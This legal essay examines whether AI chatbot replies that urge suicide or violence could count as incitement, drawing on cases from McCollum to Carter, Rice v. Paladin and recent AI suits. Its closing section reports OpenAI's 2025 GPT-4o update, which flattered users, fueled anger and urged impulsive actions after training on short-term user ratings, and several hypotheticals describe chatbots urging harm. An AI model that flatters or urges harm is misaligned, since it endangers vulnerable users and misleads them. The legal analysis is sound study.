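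In *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* (1988), the California Court of Appeal rejected every claim. Justice Croskey quoted the Brandenburg test and then restated it to suit the facts. The family had to show that Osbourne intended his music to bring about "the imminent suicide of listeners" and that it was likely to do so. Croskey did not explain why he had replaced lawless action with suicide. The family lost for other reasons. The lyrics contained no instruction to do anything at a particular time, and John was not listening to "Suicide Solution" when he died. Reasonable people also don't take song lyrics as literal commands. If Osbourne was saying that suicide is an acceptable way out of an unendurable life, the Constitution protected his right to say it.

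Other judges made the same substitution. The Los Angeles Times' *POP/ROCK* (1992) reports that two Georgia families sued Osbourne over the suicides of teenage sons who had listened to the same song, and that in 1992 the U.S. Supreme Court let stand rulings in his favor without comment. Open Casebook's summary of one of those cases, *Willer v. Osbourne* (usually cited as *Waller*), describes the lyrics as unlikely to cause "lawless activity such as suicide."

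One federal appeals court raised the question of whether the Brandenburg test covers only the advocacy of crime, but left it open, in *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine, Inc.* (1987). In August 1981, *Hustler* had printed an article about a dangerous sexual practice, with at least ten warnings that it could kill. A fourteen-year-old, Troy D., read the article, tried the practice and died. A jury found that the magazine had incited him, and awarded a total of $182,000 to his mother and to the friend who had found his body. The appeals court reversed. Judge Rubin listed what the plaintiffs would have to prove under Brandenburg, beginning with the practice being "a lawless act." He declined to decide whether Texas law prohibited the practice, or whether it had to be illegal for the test to apply, because he concluded that no fair reader could find any advocacy in an article so full of warnings.

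Rubin also doubted that the test belonged in the case at all, since incitement cases usually concern the arousal of a crowd. The opinion quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought the press should be free to call corn dealers starvers of the poor, but that a speaker might deserve punishment for telling an excited mob the same thing outside a corn dealer's house. Mill's speaker is dangerous because he can see that his audience is ready to act, and a single chatbot user can also be ready to act. A magazine writer has no way of knowing which readers are ready, but a chatbot user may have just typed that they are.

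Judge Edith Jones agreed with the outcome only because the plaintiffs had not appealed the dismissal of their other claims, such as negligence. She thought state law should define the wrong, and that Brandenburg only limits what states may do about political advocacy. She would have given the article the weaker protection that the Supreme Court had given a credit report, and let a state award damages for the death. Much of her argument depends on her low opinion of pornography, so it would not apply easily to a chatbot that also discusses history and grief. Rubin's main reply, which does apply to chatbots, was a warning that if a magazine can lose protection because a dangerous idea led to a real injury, an article on hang-gliding might lead to liability just as easily.

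The facts were the opposite in *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.*, where the harm was clearly criminal but nobody had urged it. In September 1974, NBC broadcast a film in which girls in a state-run home sexually assault another girl. Four days later, minors who had watched and discussed the scene assaulted a nine-year-old on a San Francisco beach in a similar way. Her lawyer told the jury that he would not try to prove incitement, which he described as telling people to do something, and would rely instead on "stimulation, foreseeability, negligence, proximate cause." The trial judge ended the case there. On appeal in 1981, Justice Christian upheld that decision, holding that incitement was the proper test even for a negligence claim.

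Courts have treated accidents the same way. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog hosted by Reason, lists the cases of an eleven-year-old who partly blinded himself copying a stunt from the *Mickey Mouse Club* and a thirteen-year-old who died imitating one from *The Tonight Show*. Their families lost on First Amendment grounds as well. Nobody thought the boys had broken the law. In these cases, judges seem to have used "incitement" to mean any urging direct enough to lose First Amendment protection, whatever the harm.

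That is weak authority for treating suicide as lawless action. The plaintiffs in these cases all lost because the song, film or article did not tell anyone to act, so the judges never had to decide how the law would treat one that did. A court will have to decide that question if a chatbot's transcript contains a plain instruction to die tonight. The developer would have a reason to read "lawless" literally, since the incitement exception would then not cover any suicide. The plaintiff could cite *McCollum* for the looser reading, or follow Judge Jones and argue that a test designed for political advocacy does not govern the case.

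### The radio contest

Plaintiffs in these suits often relied on *Weirum v. RKO General*, in which the California Supreme Court held a broadcaster liable without asking whether it had incited anyone. In July 1970, the Los Angeles rock station KHJ, which had 48 percent of the area's teenage audience, was running a promotion to attract more. A disc jockey drove around in a red car while the station announced where he was heading. The first listener to arrive and meet some condition, such as answering a question, won cash. Two teenagers who had just missed a prize each decided to follow the car to its next stop. They reached speeds of up to eighty miles an hour, and one of them forced another car onto the center divider, killing its driver.

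A jury awarded the man's family $300,000 against the other teenager and the station. In *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975), a unanimous court upheld the verdict in an opinion by Justice Mosk. He reasoned that the station could foresee that young listeners would race each other, and that neither entertainment nor advertising revenue justified so grave a risk. He rejected the free speech defense in a few lines, writing that the First Amendment does not permit "the infliction of physical injury merely because achieved by word, rather than act."

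Applied literally, that sentence would have decided the Osbourne and *Hustler* cases for the plaintiffs, so later courts have read *Weirum* narrowly. Christian reasoned that KHJ had urged its listeners to do something inherently dangerous, whereas NBC's viewers had acted on a mere stimulus. Rubin suggested that the contest may have had only limited protection because it was a promotional device. Croskey went further and described the broadcasts as "a specie of incitement to imminent lawless conduct."

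Croskey's description is hard to reconcile with the Brandenburg test. The speeding was lawless, imminent and likely, but nobody found that the station wanted it; the station wanted a larger audience. Either *Weirum* is an incitement case, and a company can incite people without having lawless action as its purpose, or it isn't, and a court may sometimes impose liability for dangerous words without finding incitement. Both readings would help a plaintiff against a chatbot developer, which also wants a larger audience and not a death. But a few lines in a 1975 state court decision are a weak basis for a constitutional rule, and Croskey noted that courts had been "universally reluctant" to hold public media liable without incitement.

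Croskey's reasons for distinguishing Osbourne's records from the radio contest are probably more useful to plaintiffs than *Weirum* itself. Osbourne had made the records years earlier, with no urging in "real time" and "no dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners." A chatbot is designed to interact with a particular user in real time. Croskey gave these reasons while discussing whether Osbourne owed his listeners a duty of care, after the court had already held that the First Amendment barred the suit, so they do not formally define what the Constitution protects. But in the same discussion, Croskey said that negligence liability does not violate the First Amendment when the risk of harm is very highly foreseeable. A court could apply that to a chatbot whose user has just described a plan.

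Two other arguments from *McCollum* apply differently to chatbots. The family claimed that Osbourne had a special relationship with his fans because he sang about their problems and addressed each of them as "you." Every buyer of a record hears the same "you," whereas a chatbot addresses the person typing and may mention what that person said last week. Croskey also relied on lyrics being figurative. The developer of a character chatbot could make the same argument about a line spoken by a vampire in a long-running story, but the argument would be much harder to make about a general assistant that answers in plain prose when a user asks whether to go ahead.

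### Encouraging a suicide and assisting one

Cases in which one person talked another into suicide are closer to a private conversation with a chatbot, and they include the only direct ruling here on whether suicide is lawless action. William Melchert-Dinkel, of Faribault, Minnesota, posed online as a suicidal young nurse. He befriended people who had posted on suicide forums, encouraged them to kill themselves, and falsely promised to do the same. Mark Drybrough, a 32-year-old Englishman, died in 2005, and Nadia Kajouji, a 19-year-old in Ottawa, died in 2008. Minnesota had made it a crime to intentionally advise, encourage or assist another person's suicide. A trial judge convicted Melchert-Dinkel on two counts, finding that he had "intentionally advised and encouraged" both victims.

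The Minnesota Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2014 (FindLaw, *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert–Dinkel*). The state had argued that Melchert-Dinkel's messages were incitement. The court answered that Minnesota repealed its law against suicide in 1911, and that suicide is not a crime in Britain or Canada either. It had difficulty stating any rule, consistent with the First Amendment, that would punish someone for inciting an act that is not lawless.

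The state also invoked the category of speech integral to criminal conduct. That category comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which a union picketed a wholesale distributor to make it stop selling ice to nonunion peddlers. Agreeing to stop would have violated Missouri's antitrust law, and the picketing had no other immediate purpose, so the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order against it. The Minnesota court pointed out that *Giboney* concerned conduct "in violation of a valid criminal statute," and no statute prohibited suicide. It rejected a lower court's attempt to extend the category to speech integral to conduct that is harmful but not criminal. It also refused to treat the messages as integral to the crime of aiding suicide. The statute did not require any physical help, so sending the messages would itself be the crime, and calling them integral to that crime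 would be circular.

After rejecting the exceptions, the court applied strict scrutiny, upholding the ban on assisting suicide but striking down the bans on advising and encouraging it. The court read "assist" to mean giving a specific person what he or she needs to commit suicide, and said words alone can do that, for example by giving instruction about methods. In their ordinary senses, "advise" and "encourage" covered supportive remarks with no direct causal link to a death, and even general discussions of suicide. The court sent the case back to the trial judge to decide whether Melchert-Dinkel had assisted either suicide. One justice dissented from that step, arguing that assistance requires more than speech and that the majority's reading might criminalize books. The majority replied that the statute covers only speech aimed at an individual. Minnesota's court of appeals later upheld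 the remaining ban in a prosecution of the organization Final Exit Network, in an opinion by Judge Smith (2016).

Encouragement fits the Brandenburg test better than instruction does, but this decision reverses that order for chatbots. In a Minnesota suicide case, a reply that explains a method may be assistance that the state can punish, while a reply that praises the user's courage is protected, even if the praise did more to bring about the death. The court's point about audience does help plaintiffs, because a chatbot's reply, unlike a book, is addressed to one person, although it is debatable whether a developer has "targeted" a user it doesn't know of.

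The decision may also be narrower than it appears. The court struck down the word "encourages" because the ban was too broad, so some acts of encouragement may still be unprotected. A law limited to repeatedly pressing someone known to be suicidal would raise a different question. The justices also noted that nobody had asked them to recognize a new category of unprotected speech with a long history behind it. They relied on *Snyder* to describe speech in support of suicide as a viewpoint on a matter of public concern. That description is accurate for an essay on the right to die, but it fits poorly when someone poses as a nurse to talk a lonely nineteen-year-old into suicide.

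Massachusetts reached almost the opposite conclusion five years later. Michelle Carter, seventeen, and Conrad Roy, eighteen, rarely met in person, but they texted and telephoned constantly, often about his wish to die. At first she urged him to get treatment. When he refused, she began to help him plan his suicide, complained about his delays and made him promise to go through with it. On July 12, 2014, Roy died in his truck. He and Carter spoke twice by phone that day, for more than forty minutes each time, when police believe the attempt was under way. No recording of the calls exists, but Carter later texted a friend that Roy had become frightened and got out of the truck, and that she had told him to get back in.

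The trial judge convicted Carter of involuntary manslaughter for what she said and failed to do after Roy left the truck. The judge found that Carter's pressure over the preceding two weeks was reckless but had not caused Roy's death, because until that point he was the cause of his own actions. Carter, who knew his fears, then ordered him back in, and neither called for help nor told him to get out.

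In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), Justice Kafker, writing for Massachusetts's highest court, upheld Carter's conviction. It did not matter whether suicide is lawful, because the crime was Carter's own. Massachusetts punishes anyone who recklessly causes a death, and Carter had done so with words, which made them integral to criminal conduct under *Giboney*. Kafker cited an 1816 case in which a prisoner was tried for murder after the man in the next cell killed himself at his urging. The jury acquitted him, but the court's instructions had treated such urging as a possible homicide. Kafker added that Carter's conviction would survive strict scrutiny anyway, because it punished only reckless pressure that overpowers a vulnerable person's will to live. He distinguished such pressure from general discussion of suicide and from end-of-life conversations with terminally ill adults.

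The *Giboney* argument has the same circularity that troubled the Minnesota court. Apart from failing to summon help, all Carter did was speak, so calling her speech integral to the crime comes close to calling it integral to itself. Kafker answered that manslaughter law, unlike Minnesota's statute, does not mention speech and applies to reckless conduct of every kind. That difference is real but not sufficient, because negligence law does not mention speech either, and the families who sued Osbourne still had to prove incitement. The ruling is better justified by its limit to overpowering pressure, because an order to a terrified person in the middle of an attempt is closer to coercion than to an argument about whether life is worth living.

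A chatbot resembles Carter in some ways. Kafker described her as "virtually present" and stressed that she was Roy's closest confidant and used what she knew about his anxieties. A companion chatbot may be available all day and store what its user has said about his fears. If a user types that he has started an attempt and is scared, and the chatbot tells him to continue, the facts are close to those of the last phone call. If a chatbot agrees for weeks that life is hopeless, and the user acts after closing the app, the case looks more like the two weeks of texts that the trial judge found had not caused Roy's death. The choice of category also affects which mental state must be proved, because Kafker required only recklessness, whereas a plaintiff who relies on incitement must prove specific intent.

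### Instructions and solicitation

When the user harms someone else, the act is clearly lawless, and the legal categories close to incitement become easier to use. The best precedent on instructions is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, which concerned *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual for contract killers (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013). James Perry used the manual to prepare for the murders of three people in 1993, one of them a quadriplegic child, after the ex-husband of one victim hired him. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin, which formally conceded that it had known and intended that criminals would use the book to plan murders, but argued that the First Amendment still protected it.

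The trial court agreed with Paladin, but the Fourth Circuit reversed in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997). It placed the book on the "preparing" side of Brandenburg's line between abstract teaching and preparing a group for violence, as Middle Tennessee State University notes in its summary of the case. But that line matters less under the court's main argument, which is that people who help to commit a crime are liable for that help, whatever they advocated. The imminence requirement limits punishment for advocacy, so it generally doesn't apply to assistance. The court cited many convictions of people who had taught audiences how to file false tax returns, even at political meetings of tax protesters. It acknowledged that there was much less authority for civil suits, but assumed that a state could allow damages where it could prosecute.

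The Fourth Circuit found the manual so detailed that it was "as if the instructor were literally present" with the murderer. A chatbot can come closer than any book to being a present instructor, because a user can describe a particular building or victim and ask what to do when the first idea fails. The conversation may also show that the user was planning a crime, which a bookseller would rarely know. An explanation of how a lock works is innocent on its own, but it looks less innocent after the user has said whose door the lock is on.

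*Rice* is less helpful to plaintiffs in other respects. The court thought a jury could find that *Hit Man* had virtually no value except to train murderers, whereas a general-purpose model has many lawful uses. More importantly, no developer is likely to make Paladin's concession. The court also left open whether the First Amendment sometimes bars liability for the "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that somebody could misuse information, and it had in mind publishers who address large, undifferentiated audiences. A developer could say that it is such a publisher because it offers one model to everyone. The plaintiff would answer that the audience for the reply was one person with a stated plan. The opinion gives both sides some support, because the court never had to consider information that a publisher supplies to the whole public but composes separately for each reader.

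For urging a crime, as opposed to explaining how to commit one, the relevant category is solicitation. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Hansen* (2023) set out its boundaries in a case about a swindle. Hansen took nearly $2 million from more than 450 noncitizens by promising them citizenship through "adult adoption," a path that does not exist, and advised at least one of them to stay in the country after his visa expired. Federal law made it a crime to "encourage or induce" a noncitizen to reside in the country unlawfully. Hansen argued that those verbs, in their everyday sense, would also cover op-eds and sympathetic advice, so the law was void. By seven votes to two, as SCOTUSblog records, the Court upheld the law by giving the verbs a narrower meaning from criminal law. They covered only two things:

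- Solicitation, which is the intentional encouragement of an unlawful act. The crime is complete as soon as the encouragement occurs.
- Facilitation, or aiding and abetting, which means helping a wrongdoer with the intent to further the offense. Somebody must then carry out the wrongful act.

Words may be enough for solicitation or aiding, and both require an intent to bring about a particular unlawful act. Neither definition includes imminence. So a private message urging someone to kill a named manager next month might be solicitation because it proposes a specific crime, although *Hess* protects advocacy of violence "at some indefinite future time." A chatbot message like this would help a plaintiff if a person had written it with that intent. Since nobody did, the plaintiff has the same problem proving intent as with incitement.

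*Hansen* also casts some doubt on the Minnesota decision. Both courts had to interpret the word "encourage" in a criminal statute. The Minnesota justices took its ordinary dictionary meaning, to give courage, confidence or hope, and found the ban far too broad. Nine years later, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected nearly the same meaning in favor of the narrower one. If the Minnesota court had read its statute to cover only the purposeful urging of a specific suicide, the ban on encouragement would have been more likely to survive. The parallel is imperfect, though, since the Court in *Hansen* chose the narrow meaning partly because the statute concerned encouraging a violation of law, and suicide isn't one.

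The Fourth Circuit seems to have seen no difficulty there. In *Rice*, it listed crimes that the government could not punish if the First Amendment protected speech closely tied to action. The list includes "successfully soliciting another to commit suicide," an offense in the Model Penal Code, which many legislatures have used as a template. *Rice* was not a suicide case, and the reference to suicide is not a holding, but it suggests that the literal reading of "lawless action" matters less in practice than the Minnesota opinion implies. A state can make urging suicide a crime, as most have in some form, and then defend the law as a ban on solicitation.

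### A private reply from a public product

Courts protected songs and films partly because everyone receives the same copy. Christian feared that liability could reduce adults to watching only what is fit for children, and Croskey feared that artists would have to write for their most fragile listeners. Neither NBC nor Osbourne could change the work for one troubled person without changing it for everyone else. A chatbot developer can do this to some extent, for example by having its software withhold a reply from a user who has just described a suicide attempt while still helping a novelist write a scene about one. The concern for other readers is therefore weaker for chatbots than for broadcasts, but it remains because such software makes mistakes.

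If a court looks only at the output, a chatbot resembles the person on the phone more than the song. It replies to what the user has said, addresses only that user, and can give an order at the most dangerous moment. Judges who follow *McCollum* or *Olivia N.* in such a case would be relying on decisions in which the courts stressed that none of these things had happened.

The company, by contrast, is in much the same position as the record label. Its staff made their decisions about the model before the conversation began. They know that some users are suicidal, as CBS knew that some of Osbourne's fans were troubled, but they usually don't know which ones. Croskey held that such general knowledge is not an intent that anyone die. In *Carter* and *Melchert-Dinkel*, the person who knew the victim's fears also chose the words, but in a chatbot case, perhaps nobody at the company knew the user's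 fears or chose the words. A plaintiff who compares the chatbot to Michelle Carter still has to identify a person or company with a state of mind like hers.

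## Whose intent counts when no person wrote the words

Suppose a man types to a chatbot that he is sitting in his car outside his former employer's office with a rifle, and the chatbot replies that he should go in now. If a friend had texted him the same words and wanted him to obey, a court would readily call the text incitement, because it urges an immediate crime that a man in that state may well commit. The chatbot's reply does the same, but nobody wanted the shooting, and the Brandenburg test requires specific intent.

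If a chatbot's output is speech, the First Amendment protects it unless it belongs to an unprotected category. Advocacy counts as incitement only when the speaker has lawless action as a purpose. A model has no purposes, and normally nobody at the company knows about a given conversation. On this argument, no chatbot output that counts as speech could be incitement, even if it matched a human inciter's words exactly. The law would therefore protect a machine's call to murder more strongly than a person's.

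This conclusion is awkward for people who want courts to protect chatbot output, because they often cite incitement as a limit on that protection. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* includes incitement among the outputs the First Amendment does not protect, but mentions only briefly the problem of identifying a speaker at fault. Writers who think speech requires a human intention avoid this difficulty, as Lawfare's summary of their views shows, because they don't think the output was ever protected. Everyone else has to accept the conclusion or show that the model has intent, that some person does, or that courts should stop requiring intent.

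### Why recklessness is not enough

Criminal law ranks mental states by how blameworthy they are. A person acts with purpose when he wants a result, and with knowledge when he is aware that the result is practically certain. He is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial risk, and negligent if he misses a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The first three are subjective standards because they depend on what the defendant was thinking, while negligence is an objective one.

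The Supreme Court's fullest recent discussion of these levels in speech cases is *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Over two years, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a musician, Coles Whalen, who never answered, and he opened new accounts when she blocked him. In one message he wrote "Die." Whalen stopped walking alone and canceled some performances. The Colorado courts upheld his stalking conviction after asking only how a reasonable person would understand the messages. The Supreme Court sent the case back. Justice Kagan reasoned, in SCOTUSblog's account, that this objective standard would also suppress lawful speech, because people would stay silent rather than risk jail over a misunderstanding. Colorado had to show that Counterman was at least reckless about whether his messages would be taken as threats.

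Kagan explained that recklessness is enough for threats but not for incitement because incitement is commonly "a hair's-breadth away" from political advocacy (quoted in Legal Insurrection's *Supreme Court*, 2023). The Court had required intent only in cases that arose from protests against the government or the social order, and it had a poor record of protecting dissenters before *Brandenburg*. Threats against a musician are much further from the speech that the First Amendment exists to protect.

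Kagan also wrote that the intent requirement for incitement covers civil as well as criminal punishment. More helpfully for plaintiffs, she described specific intent as "presumably equivalent to purpose or knowledge." If that is right, a plaintiff could meet the requirement by proving that somebody knew a death was practically certain, even if nobody wanted it. A court could disregard the remark because it was unnecessary in a case about threats.

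Her reason for treating incitement more strictly fits a chatbot conversation about revolution, but hardly fits one about a user's despair or his grudge against a coworker. A judge could therefore argue that recklessness should suffice when a private message urges harm and has no political content. But the Supreme Court has never divided incitement this way, and the division would be hard to apply to a user who wants to kill a politician for personal reasons.

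Justice Barrett, one of two dissenters, would have kept the objective test for threats. She argued that a threat's social value and its power to injure don't depend on what the speaker had in mind. Under her reasoning, it would not matter that a chatbot's words have no mind behind them, but the Court rejected that reasoning even for threats.

### Looking for intent in the model

Jurors have to infer purpose from words and circumstances. In *Hess*, the Supreme Court looked for a "rational inference from the import of the language" that Hess intended disorder. Suppose an employee on a company's chat line typed to the man in the car exactly what the chatbot generated. A jury could infer that the employee wanted him to go in, because people who write such sentences usually mean them. The employer might also be liable, as a delivery company can be for its driver's crash. If the company then replaces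 the employee with a model, the same sentence no longer supports that inference, because it is evidence of how the company trained the model and what the user had typed so far.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, used this comparison in April 2026, when he announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University. He said that "if this were a person on the other end of the screen," the charge would be murder (Politico, quoted in Currier 2026). But that would depend on what the person knew and wanted. Someone who gave the suspect the same advice without knowing what it was for would probably not be guilty of murder. Still, it would be strange if a company could reduce its liability by replacing its staff with software. Two Yale law professors, Ayres and Balkin (2024), argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that a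 company that uses an AI agent in place of a human one should owe the same duty of care.

Most writers reject the idea that the model itself has the intent. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, say that AI does not intend anything and that looking for its state of mind is largely fruitless. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to apply the concept to AI. They cite experiments in which autonomous AI agents persist in pursuing a goal and form their own strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They do not want to make models legal persons. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, they separate an entity's legal status from the attribution of intent, so a court could attribute a system's conduct to a developer,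 a business that uses the system, or a user.

Their approach might work for a model that steers a conversation toward violence over many replies and changes tactics whenever the user hesitates. It would help less with a single reply to the man in the car, which may only continue the excited tone of his messages. A plaintiff would also have to show that the model's goal was the lawless act itself, rather than something else that happened to lead to it. The court would still need a rule that attributes the model's intent to a company. Employer liability is the natural candidate, but courts developed it for employees, who have minds of their own and whom a plaintiff can also sue.

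### Looking for intent in the developer

A developer could have the required purpose. Suppose a group downloads an open model, trains it on terrorist manifestos and rewards the replies that leave test users more willing to attack a government office. It then offers the chatbot to lonely young men. Nobody in the group writes or reads any particular reply, but the group still intends the violence. It can do so without knowing who will be persuaded, just as someone who leaves a bomb in a station can intend to kill people without knowing who they are. The instructions for rewarding replies would be good evidence of that purpose, perhaps better than anything in a public speech.

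This example disproves the claim that chatbot output can never be incitement. But under *Hess* the speaker must intend imminent disorder, and a group that hopes to win converts over several years may not intend any of them to act soon. If the group rewarded replies that tell users to act immediately, it would have all of the required intent.

The companies that families are suing, by contrast, know that their models sometimes produce harmful replies, spend money on preventing them, and do not want anyone to die. Henderson and colleagues consider whether a court would find that such a company acted at all. Some copyright decisions hold that when software responds automatically to a request, the user is the one who acts. Henderson and colleagues still expect courts to treat designing the model as the company's own voluntary act, even though no employee decides how to answer each prompt.

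The company's state of mind is a greater obstacle. Every developer knows in general that its chatbot might encourage someone to commit suicide. In copyright and defamation cases, courts have usually required more specific knowledge, such as awareness of a particular infringing file or false statement. If courts took the same approach to incitement, a plaintiff would have to show that the company knew about the particular user or conversation. Henderson and colleagues conclude that under current rules, nobody may be liable for some harmful output.

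Kagan's suggestion that knowledge might be enough does not remove this obstacle. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can be practically certain that some of them will receive a reply urging violence or suicide, much as a carmaker knows that some of its cars will kill people. If this statistical certainty counted, every large developer would meet the intent requirement just by operating. A court that accepted knowledge in place of purpose would therefore probably require knowledge of a particular danger. A developer could have such knowledge if its software flagged a conversation, an employee read it, and the company let the chatbot continue. Even then, the employee would have to be nearly sure that harm would follow, and few people could be that sure from reading a transcript.

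Henderson and colleagues also describe a perverse incentive for companies not to study their models' harmful replies. A company that studies them and retrains its model to avoid them makes its users safer, but it also creates a record of what it knew. Courts can partly correct for this with the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. It is unclear whether courts would apply that doctrine to a general risk. The incentive is weaker under the Brandenburg test than under a recklessness standard, because knowing about a risk does not amount to wanting the harm, and a company's efforts to prevent harmful replies are evidence that it didn't want them.

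### What Starbuck's suit against Google adds

In a defamation case, a Delaware judge has already had to consider how to find a state of mind inside an AI company. Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google over 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly made about him between August and October 2025, including made-up accusations of sexual assault and a made-up criminal record. For Google's motion to dismiss, both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure, so he has to meet the *Sullivan* standard of knowing or reckless falsehood.

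On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams denied the motion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. He followed an established rule that a plaintiff suing an institution must bring the state of mind "home" to the people in it who were responsible for the publication. Adams applied this rule to Google's employees and did not look for malice in the AI tools themselves.

Starbuck relied partly on warnings he had given Google. He had tagged the company and some of its executives in posts on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and its legal department had received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The first statement he sued over dates from August 14. He also alleged that Google's AI had generated an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams accepted both allegations for the time being, because a Delaware court dismisses a claim only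 if recovery is not reasonably conceivable, an easier standard for plaintiffs than the federal one.

The supposed admission is poor evidence because a model that can generate a false criminal record can also generate a false admission about its own design. Google argued that manipulative prompts had produced the admission. The letters are more serious evidence. Adams contrasted them with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court ruled for the developer after the parties had gathered evidence. There, nothing showed that anyone at OpenAI could have known the reply would probably be false.

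Warnings would help a plaintiff less in an incitement case than in a defamation case. A false statement about Starbuck can recur in the same form, and a company that knows about it can watch for his name. A family that writes to a developer about one suicide warns it about a type of reply, but not about the next user. Warnings also prove knowledge at most, which is enough for defamation but meets the Brandenburg test only if Kagan's aside is correct and the knowledge is specific enough.

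Adams remarked that creating and managing AI tools is "certainly a team effort," and declined to rule out that the legal department was among those responsible for the output. This could make purpose very difficult to prove. An engineer may know that the model flatters people in crisis, a product manager may want longer conversations, and a reviewer may have read an alarming transcript. If the plaintiff must prove that responsible individuals had the required state of mind, as in *Starbuck*, a court might not let a jury combine what these employees knew and wanted, and even the combination would not show that they wanted anyone to die.

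### The business that deploys the model and the user who writes the persona

When a second company builds an app on a developer's model, its intentions can be easier to prove, because it writes the chatbot's standing instructions in ordinary English. An instruction to urge users toward violence would prove intent. A more realistic instruction would tell the chatbot to stay in character, never discourage the user and keep the conversation going. A company that writes this wants to retain customers. It may be reckless about what happens to a suicidal customer, but the suicide is not its purpose.

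Ayres and Balkin would divide responsibility among the companies according to their roles, as the law does with the various makers of a finished product. One company may do the pretraining, another the later training, and a third may offer the service. This division works for negligence because each company can fail at its own task. It does not help a plaintiff who must prove purpose, because companies that each lack the purpose do not acquire it by working together.

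On some apps, users write the personas. Suppose a user creates a militia commander who gives orders to his followers, and makes the character available to strangers. If the user hopes that some of them will carry out real attacks, he is the inciter and the chatbot is his instrument, much as if he had hired an actor to improvise the orders. Similarly, Ayres and Balkin argue that a person who designs a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure has acted with actual malice. Henderson and colleagues think a court might treat someone who uses elaborate prompts to produce harmful output as a superseding cause, meaning a later actor whose conduct relieves the developer of responsibility. The plaintiff could still argue that the developer was negligent in making this manipulation easy.

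If the user only wanted a good war story, and a stranger took the commander's orders seriously, nobody intended any violence. Henderson and colleagues discuss a related problem in defamation. They distinguish a user who asks a model what crimes a man has committed, and wants facts, from one who asks for a story in which the man commits a robbery, and knows the result is fiction. They would hold the second user responsible for later passing the story off as true. The comparison helps the developer of a role-play app only as long as the person chatting knows that the commander is fictional, and the people most likely to obey him may be those who no longer know this.

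A federal appeals court recently placed responsibility on the user of an AI assistant, though the case was about hacking. Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an AI assistant that can shop on the user's instructions. The assistant sends screenshots of a page to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store, and it sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and under a similar California law. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), Perplexity argued that any intent to enter the protected parts of Amazon's site belonged to the user, who had directed everything the assistant did.

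On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. It held that the user, with help from Perplexity's assistant, was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. The court reasoned that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person," and so could not access them on Perplexity's behalf (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling, saying that users operate the tool and Perplexity does not. On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (Yona, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*).

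This decision gives a chatbot developer only weak support for arguing that the user is also responsible for whatever the chatbot writes. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the outcome depended on the product's architecture, in which the user's browser communicated with Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did. A chatbot's reply, by contrast, usually comes from the company's own servers. Comet's users had also asked the assistant to shop, so its actions matched their purposes, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for comfort has not asked to be told to kill. The judges were interpreting a criminal statute, whose ambiguities courts resolve in the defendant's favor, and they expressly left tort claims open. In comments attached to McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman adds that a company that does enough to facilitate its users' activities may cross an undefined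 line and become the legally relevant actor.

The Delaware judge looked for fault among Google's staff, while the Ninth Circuit looked to the customer at the keyboard. The laws explain much of the difference. Defamation law concerns the state of mind of whoever published a statement, and the hacking statute concerns who entered a computer. In an incitement suit, a court would probably start with the company, as Adams did. The user is the person the words persuaded, so his intent to commit the act cannot count as the intent of a speaker who urged him to do it.

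### Flattery that nobody chose

The harm that developers are most likely to cause by accident is the hardest to connect with anyone's intent. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

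OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals during alignment training. For this update, it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

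Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the company's published rules for the model discourage flattery. OpenAI released the new version because users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call."

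If this version had told the man in the car to go in, a plaintiff could not have shown specific intent, because OpenAI had told its model not to behave this way and withdrew the update within days. Recklessness would have been arguable but difficult to prove. It requires consciously disregarding a danger, and although the company knew about sycophancy in general, its testers had seen it mostly as a problem of tone and style. Negligence would have been the natural claim. Now that OpenAI has published its explanation, a developer that releases a model with the same tendency can no longer easily say that it was unaware of the danger. Its state of mind may therefore be closer to recklessness, though no closer to specific intent.

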